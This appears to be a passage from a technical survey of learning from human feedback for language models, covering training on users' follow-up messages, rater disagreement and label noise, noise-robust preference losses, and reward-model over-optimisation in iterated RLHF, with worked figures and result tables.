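One way to use a follow-up message is to have a model rewrite the answer using it, as it would with a critique. Jin and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites to the original answers. As a control, they trained another copy on rewrites that the model made without the user's message. An AI judge compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original replies to the same users. Llama without this extra training won 32.5% of the time, the control 46.3% and the model trained with users' messages 52.0%. On two standard tests, the two trained models scored within about a point of each other, so the users' messages seem to have helped mainly with the kinds of request those users made.

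The researchers used reward models to discard poor prompts and any rewrite that scored below the original. Without this filter, the gain over the untrained model fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Variety also helped, as messages from 1,268 users gave better results than the same amount of data from 10.

Ten people also compared the trained model with the untrained one and preferred the trained model 72.6% of the time. They didn't compare it with the control, so this result can't show what the users' messages contributed. Those messages also didn't quite match the answers in the training data. Users had been complaining about ChatGPT's answers, which the team replaced with new ones from Llama to avoid training on OpenAI's outputs.

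The second way skips the rewrite. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used a version of the self-teaching method described for critiques, with the user's next message in place of the critique. For each token of the original answer, the model calculates

log( probability with the message / probability without it ).

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive value and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose "twelve" had a probability of 60% in the egg recipe, and 15% once the model had read "Mine came out hard." Its value would be −1.39, so training would make "twelve" less likely. The cooling advice would be about equally probable with or without the user's reply, so training would barely change it. If the user instead changes the subject, for example by asking for the product of 27 and 4,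 every token's value stays close to zero.

The researchers trained small open models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained signs of feedback. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a general test scored by an AI judge, and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard prompts. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, it rose to 50.7 on AlpacaEval but fell to 13.4 on the hard prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts.

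The old answers came from older GPT models, so copying them can't explain these gains. When the team trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, the model's replies fit that preference better than the original version's more than 85% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish sincere users from those trying to push the model towards unsafe behaviour.

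### When follow-ups make a model worse

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without the complaint in the prompt, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the rewrites. GPT-4 then scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench.

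| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Chatbot Arena | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its original score of 26.0. One possible reason is that users often follow up by asking for something they left out of the first request, such as a label on the y-axis of a chart. A model that trains on the rewrites learns to guess at unstated wishes. This may help with a short, vague question, but it makes the model less faithful to a long request that already specifies everything.

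The team also tried KTO, using praise and complaints to label answers as good or bad. KTO had worked well with labels taken from a comparison dataset, but the results were mixed with labels from real conversations. Vicuna barely changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench, while Mistral mostly improved, by a lot with WildChat data but only slightly with Chatbot Arena data. The labels were part of the problem, because the automatic detector got many messages wrong and users often praised answers that the model should have refused to give.

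### AI judges often miss the fix

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users' feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that the usual evaluations hide its value. They collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had pointed out a fault. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, each revised every faulty answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. An AI judge that could see the feedback decided whether each revision had fixed the fault. Then the judge compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and picked the better one.

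| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the fault | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred the fixed answer in those cases | 34% | 54% |

For the larger model, the judge preferred the unfixed answer in 63% of the clear cases and called the rest a tie.

The results on real conversations depend on the judge's verdicts about what was fixed, which are doubtful. In a check of 63 cases, people's labels and the judge's agreed with a κ of only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A message like "That is incorrect" doesn't contain the right answer, so the judge often had no way to know whether a revision was right. The test also favours revisions made with feedback, because it measures whether they followed the message the reviser had read, so a revision that obeyed a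 mistaken user would count as a fix.

A second experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers took answers to 500 hard questions and used a model to insert errors, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step. Agreement with people was much higher (κ = 0.81). Simulated user feedback raised the share of fixed answers from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 49% to 81% for the smaller one. For the smaller model, an explanation of how to fix the error added 32 percentage points, a description of the problem added 17, and even a bare statement that something was wrong added 10.

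The judge still missed many of the fixes. When only the revision made with feedback had removed the planted error, the judge preferred that revision 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller. When it compared an original answer with a damaged copy that was otherwise almost identical, though, it chose the original about 97% to 99% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways, and those made without feedback changed style more and content less, so a polished answer that kept the error could beat a plainer, correct one.

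Judges also seem to have trouble with errors they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time if it could also repair the error unaided, and 72% if it needed feedback to do so.

This could explain part of what Liu and colleagues found. When they compared rewrites made with and without the complaint, a reward model preferred those made with it only 48% of the time, and 19% when the model couldn't see the complaint. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no model, so they can't show that biased judging caused the drop of up to 20 points on WildBench. They also selected their feedback more strictly, with a filter that kept 48% of it. The filter removed complaints from which a developer can't learn what the next person wants, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues trained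 on complaints without this filter, which may be another reason why their models learned to add things that nobody had asked for.

### Watching people use a website

Some faults appear only when someone tries to use the product. A web page can look fine in a screenshot but have a search button that does nothing. In Apple's study with designers, judges saw only screenshots, and typed comments didn't improve the model. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recordings of people at work would be more useful than their written comments. The method is called RELIEF.

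Two code-writing models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling-Small, each built 100 imitations of real websites. Twenty-four people did tasks on these sites, such as searching for a product, while a browser extension recorded the screen. This produced 355 usable recordings, about seven and a half hours of video. Afterwards the participants watched their own recordings and wrote down the problems they had run into. Gemini 3.8 also analyzed the recordings and listed the problems it found, including moments when the user seemed confused. For comparison, one AI agent used the websites and another only read their code.

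A coding agent repaired the websites according to each set of critiques. The model had to learn to build the good version from the start, so the researchers traced each changed line back to the step in which the model had first written it, and edited that step. They replayed the edited steps to check that these produced the repaired website, then fine-tuned the original model to imitate them.

The fine-tuned models built 14 new websites each, and an AI agent attempted 184 tasks on them.

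| Source of critiques | Number of critiques | Tasks completed, Inkling | Tasks completed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Users' written comments | 341 | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Recordings of users | 585 | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| AI agent using the website | 544 | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| AI agent reading the code | 2,979 | 71.7% | 83.2% |

Six people also compared pairs of websites without knowing which model had built them. The models trained on recordings had the highest Elo scores (1014 for Qwen and 1023 for Inkling), above both the original models (1007 and 997) and the models trained on written comments. But the 95% intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance. The scores probably also understate any real differences, because every model started at 1000 and took part in only 80 comparisons, each of which could move its score by less than 4 points.

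The recordings produced 72% more critiques than the users wrote and led to larger repairs, so their advantage may come partly from the amount of feedback. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the agent that read the code produced by far the most critiques, and the models trained on them did worst. Those critiques were the most useful, or tied for most useful, in the researchers' tests of the repaired websites, so a critique that helps repair one website may still be poor training material.

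The comparison between what people do and what they say also involves a difference in who wrote the feedback. A strong AI model turned the recordings into critiques, while the written comments came from people with varying experience, nine of whom had never taken part in usability testing. The agent that used the websites without any people involved came within four completed tasks of the recordings for Inkling and within two for Qwen. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a person or an agent try out the website.

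## How much do raters disagree, and what does that cost?

Two people who compare the same two answers pick the same winner about seven times in ten. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters, and experts who judged long research reports in 2026 agreed slightly less often. Some of this disagreement is error, which weakens the training signal, and some comes from real differences in what people want, which a majority vote hides.

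### How often raters agree

Percent agreement makes raters look better than they are, because two people flipping coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If raters choose each side half the time, 73% agreement gives κ = 0.46. Cohen's κ measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss's κ measures it among larger groups.

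Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). For *SpeechCritic* (2026), three raters chose between spoken translations of an English sentence into Japanese or Spanish. Two clinically trained experts scored chatbots' emotional support for *What Users Cannot See* (2026), and three people scored outputs for *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation.

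| Study | Form of feedback | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Comparisons of answers | About 73% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Comparisons of long answers | κ = 0.47 |
| Lv and colleagues, 2026 | Comparisons of reports, by experts | 71.4%, κ = 0.43 |
| *SpeechCritic*, 2026 | Comparisons of speech | 73% (Japanese), 65% (Spanish) |
| *What Users Cannot See*, 2026 | Expert ratings of emotional support | κ from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the quality judged |
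| *M-GATE*, 2026 | Ratings | 46–53% identical, 78–82% within one point |

(The speech percentages follow from the study's counts of unanimous and split votes.)

Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the two best for each question, so the choices were close. The experts' 71.4% therefore doesn't show that they were careless. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed much more when the systems they compared differed clearly in quality. Close choices may also explain the near-chance rankings by Apple's designers.

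κ becomes uninformative when nearly every judgement falls in one category. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time and still had a κ of −0.01, because chance alone predicted 97.77%.

An agreement rate also differs from an accuracy rate. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and every rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% when q is 84%. So at 73% agreement, each rater would be wrong only 16% of the time, even if all the disagreement were error.

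### Slips, haste and unclear instructions

Some raters disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once in PRISM, a dataset that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes as covering 1,500 people in 75 countries. In 20% of cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

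The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater gave the same answer very different scores. They judged that 25 involved content on which nobody would have a real opinion, such as a greeting. In another 14, the rater could reasonably have seen the answer in more than one way. For example, a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" can seem balanced or evasive, and one person scored the same reply 87 and 54.

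Many raters also work under time pressure. For the report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. About 69% of those surveyed had target times for their tasks, and more than half of that group said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback, whereas CH-Wang's annotators took seven minutes just to compare two long answers.

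Only 14% of the workers said their employer's performance standards were completely clear, and 13% said they never received tasks for which they lacked training. One fact-checker described instructions that changed three or four times in a row. The survey suggests that some errors come from how companies organise the work, but it didn't measure accuracy. The respondents may also not be typical, because the union recruited them through social media and worker networks.

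Careful people can also interpret the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each may score very consistently, so having them rate the same outputs again wouldn't reveal the problem. More time would reduce careless mistakes, but only clearer instructions would reduce this kind of disagreement.

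### Differences of taste and values

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of answers where raters picked different winners and at least one rater had a strong preference. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, and 24% in Nvidia's HelpSteer2. The researchers read 50 such pairs from each dataset and listed the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and a vague prompt was one in about a fifth of each. Errors in an answer were a likely cause in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

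In the egg example, one rater may want only the cooking time while another welcomes the advice on cooling. But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement themselves, with only moderate agreement (κ of about 0.6), and a difference in length between two answers may not be why raters disagreed.

Raters also disagree because their values differ. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. People within a group also disagreed widely. Krippendorff's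 α, which like κ is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity within each group.

### What a majority vote hides

Developers who collect several labels for a pair often train only on the majority's choice. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. A single rater picks A 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 under the Bradley-Terry model. A majority of three picks A 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%, so the gap grows to 1.29 and then 2.21, even though people's preferences are the same. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) also shows in theory that models trained on majority votes become less well calibrated as the number of labels per item grows, and that keeping every label avoids this.

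Zhang and colleagues found this overconfidence in practice. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined ratings predicted an average score gap of 1.57 points for pairs of answers on which raters agreed and 1.22 for pairs on which they disagreed. Training on every rater's label reduced the gaps but didn't help the model tell the two kinds of pair apart. A single score can't show that half of people love an answer and half dislike it.

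Their alternative predicts an average score and a spread for each answer. It predicted individual preferences as well as Bradley-Terry did. Given one strongly divided pair and one other pair from MultiPref, it identified the divided one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for Bradley-Terry. A developer could then remove divided pairs or train the model to ask what the user wants. The researchers didn't train a generative model this way, so the effect on outputs is unknown. AI judges also overlook disagreement. The one they tested picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73% of its agreed ones.

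Ali and colleagues trained generative models and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority vote. However, keeping every rating also left about three times as many ratings to learn from, which may explain part of the gain.

They also trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on ratings from liberals, White participants and women scored 3 to 5 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives, Black participants and men, respectively. So the choice of raters changes the model, but whether it improves the model depends on whose idea of toxicity the test uses. Training a separate model for each group also leaves disagreement within the group unresolved.

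### The cost of a flipped label

Suppose raters record the wrong choice on a random share ε of pairs. If the true probability of preferring A is p, the data show A winning with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, p′ is 0.74, and the learned reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still gets the higher reward, as it would for any ε below 0.5, but training favours it less. Suppose the starting model gives A 10% of the time and the weaker answer 90%. With λ = 1, training on the true gap would raise A's share to 50%, but training on the noisy gap would raise it only to 24%.

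Developers can only partly compensate by lowering λ, because noise shrinks large gaps the most. With ε = 0.2, p′ can't exceed 0.8, so no gap can exceed 1.39. A dangerous answer may then score only slightly below a mediocre one.

Noise makes each label less informative. Flipping a random fraction ε of labels multiplies the preferred output's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, so finding the winner of a close pair takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

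Errors that always favour one kind of answer do more damage, because extra data can't average them out. Suppose 55% of people prefer a short answer to a long one. Random errors at a rate of 20% would reduce its share of the labels to 53%. If a fifth of raters instead always chose the longer answer, the short one would get 44% and lose. ("Which biases do raters pass on, and how does training enlarge them?" covers such errors.)

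Real rating errors may not be random. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points lower on a 100-point harm scale than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who scores every prompt 100 looks perfectly consistent, so this measure may favour strict raters.

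### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong preference labels affect outputs. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels and trained a small model with DPO. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This acceleration fits the formula for how many labels a close pair needs. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels were random.

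By some estimates, crowd workers' choices differ from experts' in 19% to 37% of cases. If all those differences were errors, many datasets would be close to the range where further noise does substantial harm.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and several losses designed for noisy labels. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in datasets that already contained errors. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% would raise the share of wrong labels to 44%, since some flips would correct existing errors. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its starting model, as judged by GPT-5.

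| Loss | Dialogue: 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | Summaries: 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO (new) | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

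Flipping 40% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's performance by about 16 points on both tasks. The drop was smaller in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), where DPO's win rate fell from 83.0% to 79.6% as noise rose from 10% to 30%.

### Losses that expect mistakes

The losses in the table handle labeling mistakes differently. cDPO trains the model to prefer the chosen answer with a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1, but this brought almost no improvement. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced rDPO, which adjusts the loss so that the effect of randomly flipped labels cancels out on average.

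UDPO builds the flipping formula into the loss. Write Δ for the DPO margin between the chosen and rejected answers, and a for ε/(1 − ε). The loss is

−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)].

When the model strongly favours the rejected answer, DPO makes a large correction, whereas UDPO treats the label as probably wrong and makes little correction. With ε set to 0.2, the slope of the UDPO loss at Δ = −5 is 0.02, compared with 0.99 for DPO. The drawback, which KTO shares, is that correct labels also have little effect when the model strongly favours the other answer.

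Part of the improvement may be unrelated to noise. IPO, an older variant of DPO that doesn't estimate an error rate, beat DPO by 14 points on summaries before the researchers flipped any labels.

A more basic problem is that UDPO assumes every pair has one right answer. If 70% of people prefer A because tastes differ, and the developer assumes a 30% error rate, the corrected preference for A is 100%. The loss then removes the minority's opinion more thoroughly than a majority vote would. It makes much more sense when raters are checking facts than when they are choosing a tone.

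### Filtering out bad labels

Developers can also discard pairs without a clear winner. Gao and colleagues found that this helped when errors were concentrated on close choices, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help when errors were equally likely on every pair, and very strict filtering hurt because too little data remained. They judged how clear each winner was using the same reward model that defined the correct choices, which real developers can't do. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't reduce the damage from noise.

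*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides evidence for filtering at a much larger scale. Adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. But filtering by agreement has the same drawback as a majority vote, because it removes the pairs where people's tastes or values differ.

### More raters or more items?

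If three independent raters are each right 73% of the time, their majority vote is right 82% of the time. The gain is smaller if the raters share a bias, and the labels cost three times as much.

For training, it's usually better to spend that money on new pairs. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 3,000 pairs with one label each are worth about 635 error-free labels, while 1,000 pairs with three labels each are worth about 411. But three raters per pair give better value once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a judgement. Long research reports might cost that much to prepare, but short chatbot answers rarely do.

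*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also found that labelling many examples once works better than labelling fewer repeatedly, provided that examples are cheap and raters are good enough. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how to divide a fixed budget for labelling emotions. Spreading the labels across more items worked better in all 15 tests, and a second extra label on the same item improved predictions about a third as much as the first extra label.

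Several raters per item make more sense when a developer needs to know how people feel about each item. With only three raters, the dissenting vote in a 2–1 split might be a mistake or a real minority view, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that preference scores needed three or four raters per item for moderate reliability and about nine for good. Final evaluations can need even more. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number ranged from 9 to 100, depending on the dataset and the statistical method.

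Reward models that adapt to individuals need feedback from many people, even if each person judges only a few items. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows that, with a fixed group of raters, some error remains no matter how many examples each person labels.

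## How long does one batch of feedback stay useful?

Feedback stays useful as long as the model's outputs resemble the ones raters judged, but training on that feedback makes them less similar. New judgements of the current model's outputs usually help. But if the outputs people pick also become the next model's training data, that model's outputs can become less varied.

### Why feedback ages

Suppose raters compare answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones are usually better because they leave less out. A reward model fitted to these comparisons may learn that longer is better, which is accurate enough up to 200 words. Training the generative model against this reward model then lengthens its answers to 400 words and later to 800. The score keeps rising, although no rater judged an answer longer than 200 words.

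Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and mention seeing trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Meta's chatbot, which learned from users' heart reactions to say goodbye too often, probably failed in a similar way.

### How real quality rises and then falls

Measuring this decline with people would have taken far too many labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

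The small reward models' scores kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. Write d for √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to the results. They differ between methods and between reward models, and are unrelated to the penalty weight λ. Roughly, α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

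For best-of-n, the slope of the true reward curve is α − 2βd, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL of 4. Best-of-n has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 4 at about 147 draws, the best choice in this example.

| Draws (n) | Distance d | True reward |
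|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, 16 draws give 90% of the possible gain, and 60,000 draws are barely better than four. The team chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted their results for up to 60,000 well.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain.

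Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error behind these curves. The first is noise in the reward model's score. If the score is the true quality plus an independent error that varies just as much, half of every point gained is error, but real quality still rises, only more slowly. The researchers attribute the fall in quality mainly to the second kind of error, which occurs when outputs are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Fresh feedback can correct this second kind but does little about noise.

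Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the true reward at a given KL distance from the starting model. The team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

### How far the curves apply to people

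One of the paper's sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With 1,000 draws, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the large model scored much lower. With 30,000 draws, it picked one about a pothole, which the large model scored above the sponge (0.55 against 0.48), though most people would prefer the sponge. The curves measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one, so they leave out any gap between the large model's scores and what people want.

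The pattern extends to training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### Collecting feedback in rounds

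The obvious remedy is to collect new judgements on the current model's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits this approach to Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who used it in 2022 because their reward models had been trained on too few high-scoring answers to score them reliably. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and Meta's Llama models as cases where repeated rounds worked.

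Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final true reward is higher by

β · d · log k.

Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for very many short rounds.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of feedback on a model with 410 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs for 1,000 prompts in place of human raters. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When they restarted from the original model in every round, the fourth-round score stayed positive even at that divergence.

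This held even when they trained the reward model only on the newest 1,000 pairs. That was no more labels than in the first round, so the improvement must have come from the choice of outputs to label. Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked even better, so old feedback is worth keeping.

Restarting each time was the safest choice. When the team continued from the previous round's model, the model couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. With most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, as expected from the logarithm, and some over-optimisation always remained.

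Fresh labels may also be much more useful than old ones. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team updated the reward model and the language model continually as new choices arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on a fixed set of 200,000. The gain didn't come from timing alone, because the method also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used it to decide what to ask about. By extrapolation, the team expects a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels.

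### Fresh outputs, same judge

New rounds of feedback usually change both the outputs and the reward model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only the outputs. The researchers, at Meta, used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers to users' prompts. The same reward model scored the answers throughout, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. In one run, the model wrote all its answers before training began. In the others, an updated copy wrote new answers every few steps. The researchers also trained separate models on mathematics, where a program checked the answers.

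| When the model wrote its training answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Mathematics (Math500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| All before training | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Updated every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9% |
| Updated every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Updated every 5 steps | 58.5 | 49.8 | – |
| Updated every step | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7% |

(GPT-4o judged the first two tests.)

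Fresh answers helped a lot, even when the judge stayed the same. They didn't have to come from the latest version of the model, so developers can generate them in batches. But on chat prompts, updating only every 100 steps made training unstable.

Training on fresh outputs can't correct for what the reward model fails to measure. The chat-trained model that updated every step scored 35.0% on the mathematics test, well below the original Llama. Answers also grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher. AlpacaEval corrects for length, and the team allowed for it when choosing which version to keep.

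*CroCo* (2026) reports the opposite in work on several languages, where DPO did worse on fresh outputs than on a fixed set. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which training on live scores of the model's own changing outputs amplified the reward model's biases. One reward model scored every language, which may have made its biases worse than those of Meta's reward model. Fresh outputs seem to help only if the judge can still assess them.

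### Getting more from old labels

Developers who can't afford to collect new feedback can reweight the old feedback. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model at intervals during training, giving more weight to old examples that the current model is more likely to produce than the old model was. If an answer is now three times as likely as when raters judged it, it counts about three times as much. The method beat the baselines on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, developers need to know how likely the old model was to produce each answer, and reweighting can't supply judgements on kinds of answers that the old model never wrote.

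### When new rounds fail

Repeated rounds have their own weakness, because the model being trained also produces the data for the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that a model can exploit a reward model's blind spots so thoroughly that retraining the reward model on the resulting outputs reinforces its errors. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the simulated rater's preferences. Increasing its capacity helped substantially.

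Their remedy adds a correction to each output's score. If retraining has just lowered the reward model's score for an output, the earlier score was probably too high, so the method lowers it further. The researchers tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with another small Llama simulating the rater. An AI judge compared the models' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The corrected model beat a model given ordinary repeated training on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374. A version that consulted the simulated rater when computing the correction won 440 and lost 256, but real developers would have to pay for those extra judgements.

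The team also retrained only the last layer of the reward model, which made failure fairly likely. The test shows that repeated rounds can go wrong, but not how often they do in full-scale training.

### When people's picks become the next training set

People's picks can also become training examples directly, without a reward model or preference pairs. Midjourney, an image generator, shows four images for each prompt, and the user chooses one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects the enlarged images, and anyone can train a new model on them.

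Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are of type A and 40% of type B, and people who see one of each choose A 60% of the time. Each person sees two outputs and picks one. Both are A in 36% of cases, and the pair is mixed in 48%. The share of A among the picks is therefore

0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 64.8%.

A model that imitates the picks produces A 64.8% of the time, and the next round starts from that share. A's share reaches 81% after five rounds, 93% after ten and 99% after twenty. By then B has almost disappeared, although people still choose it 40% of the time when they see both. Starting with very little A only delays this, because a small share grows by about a fifth each round.

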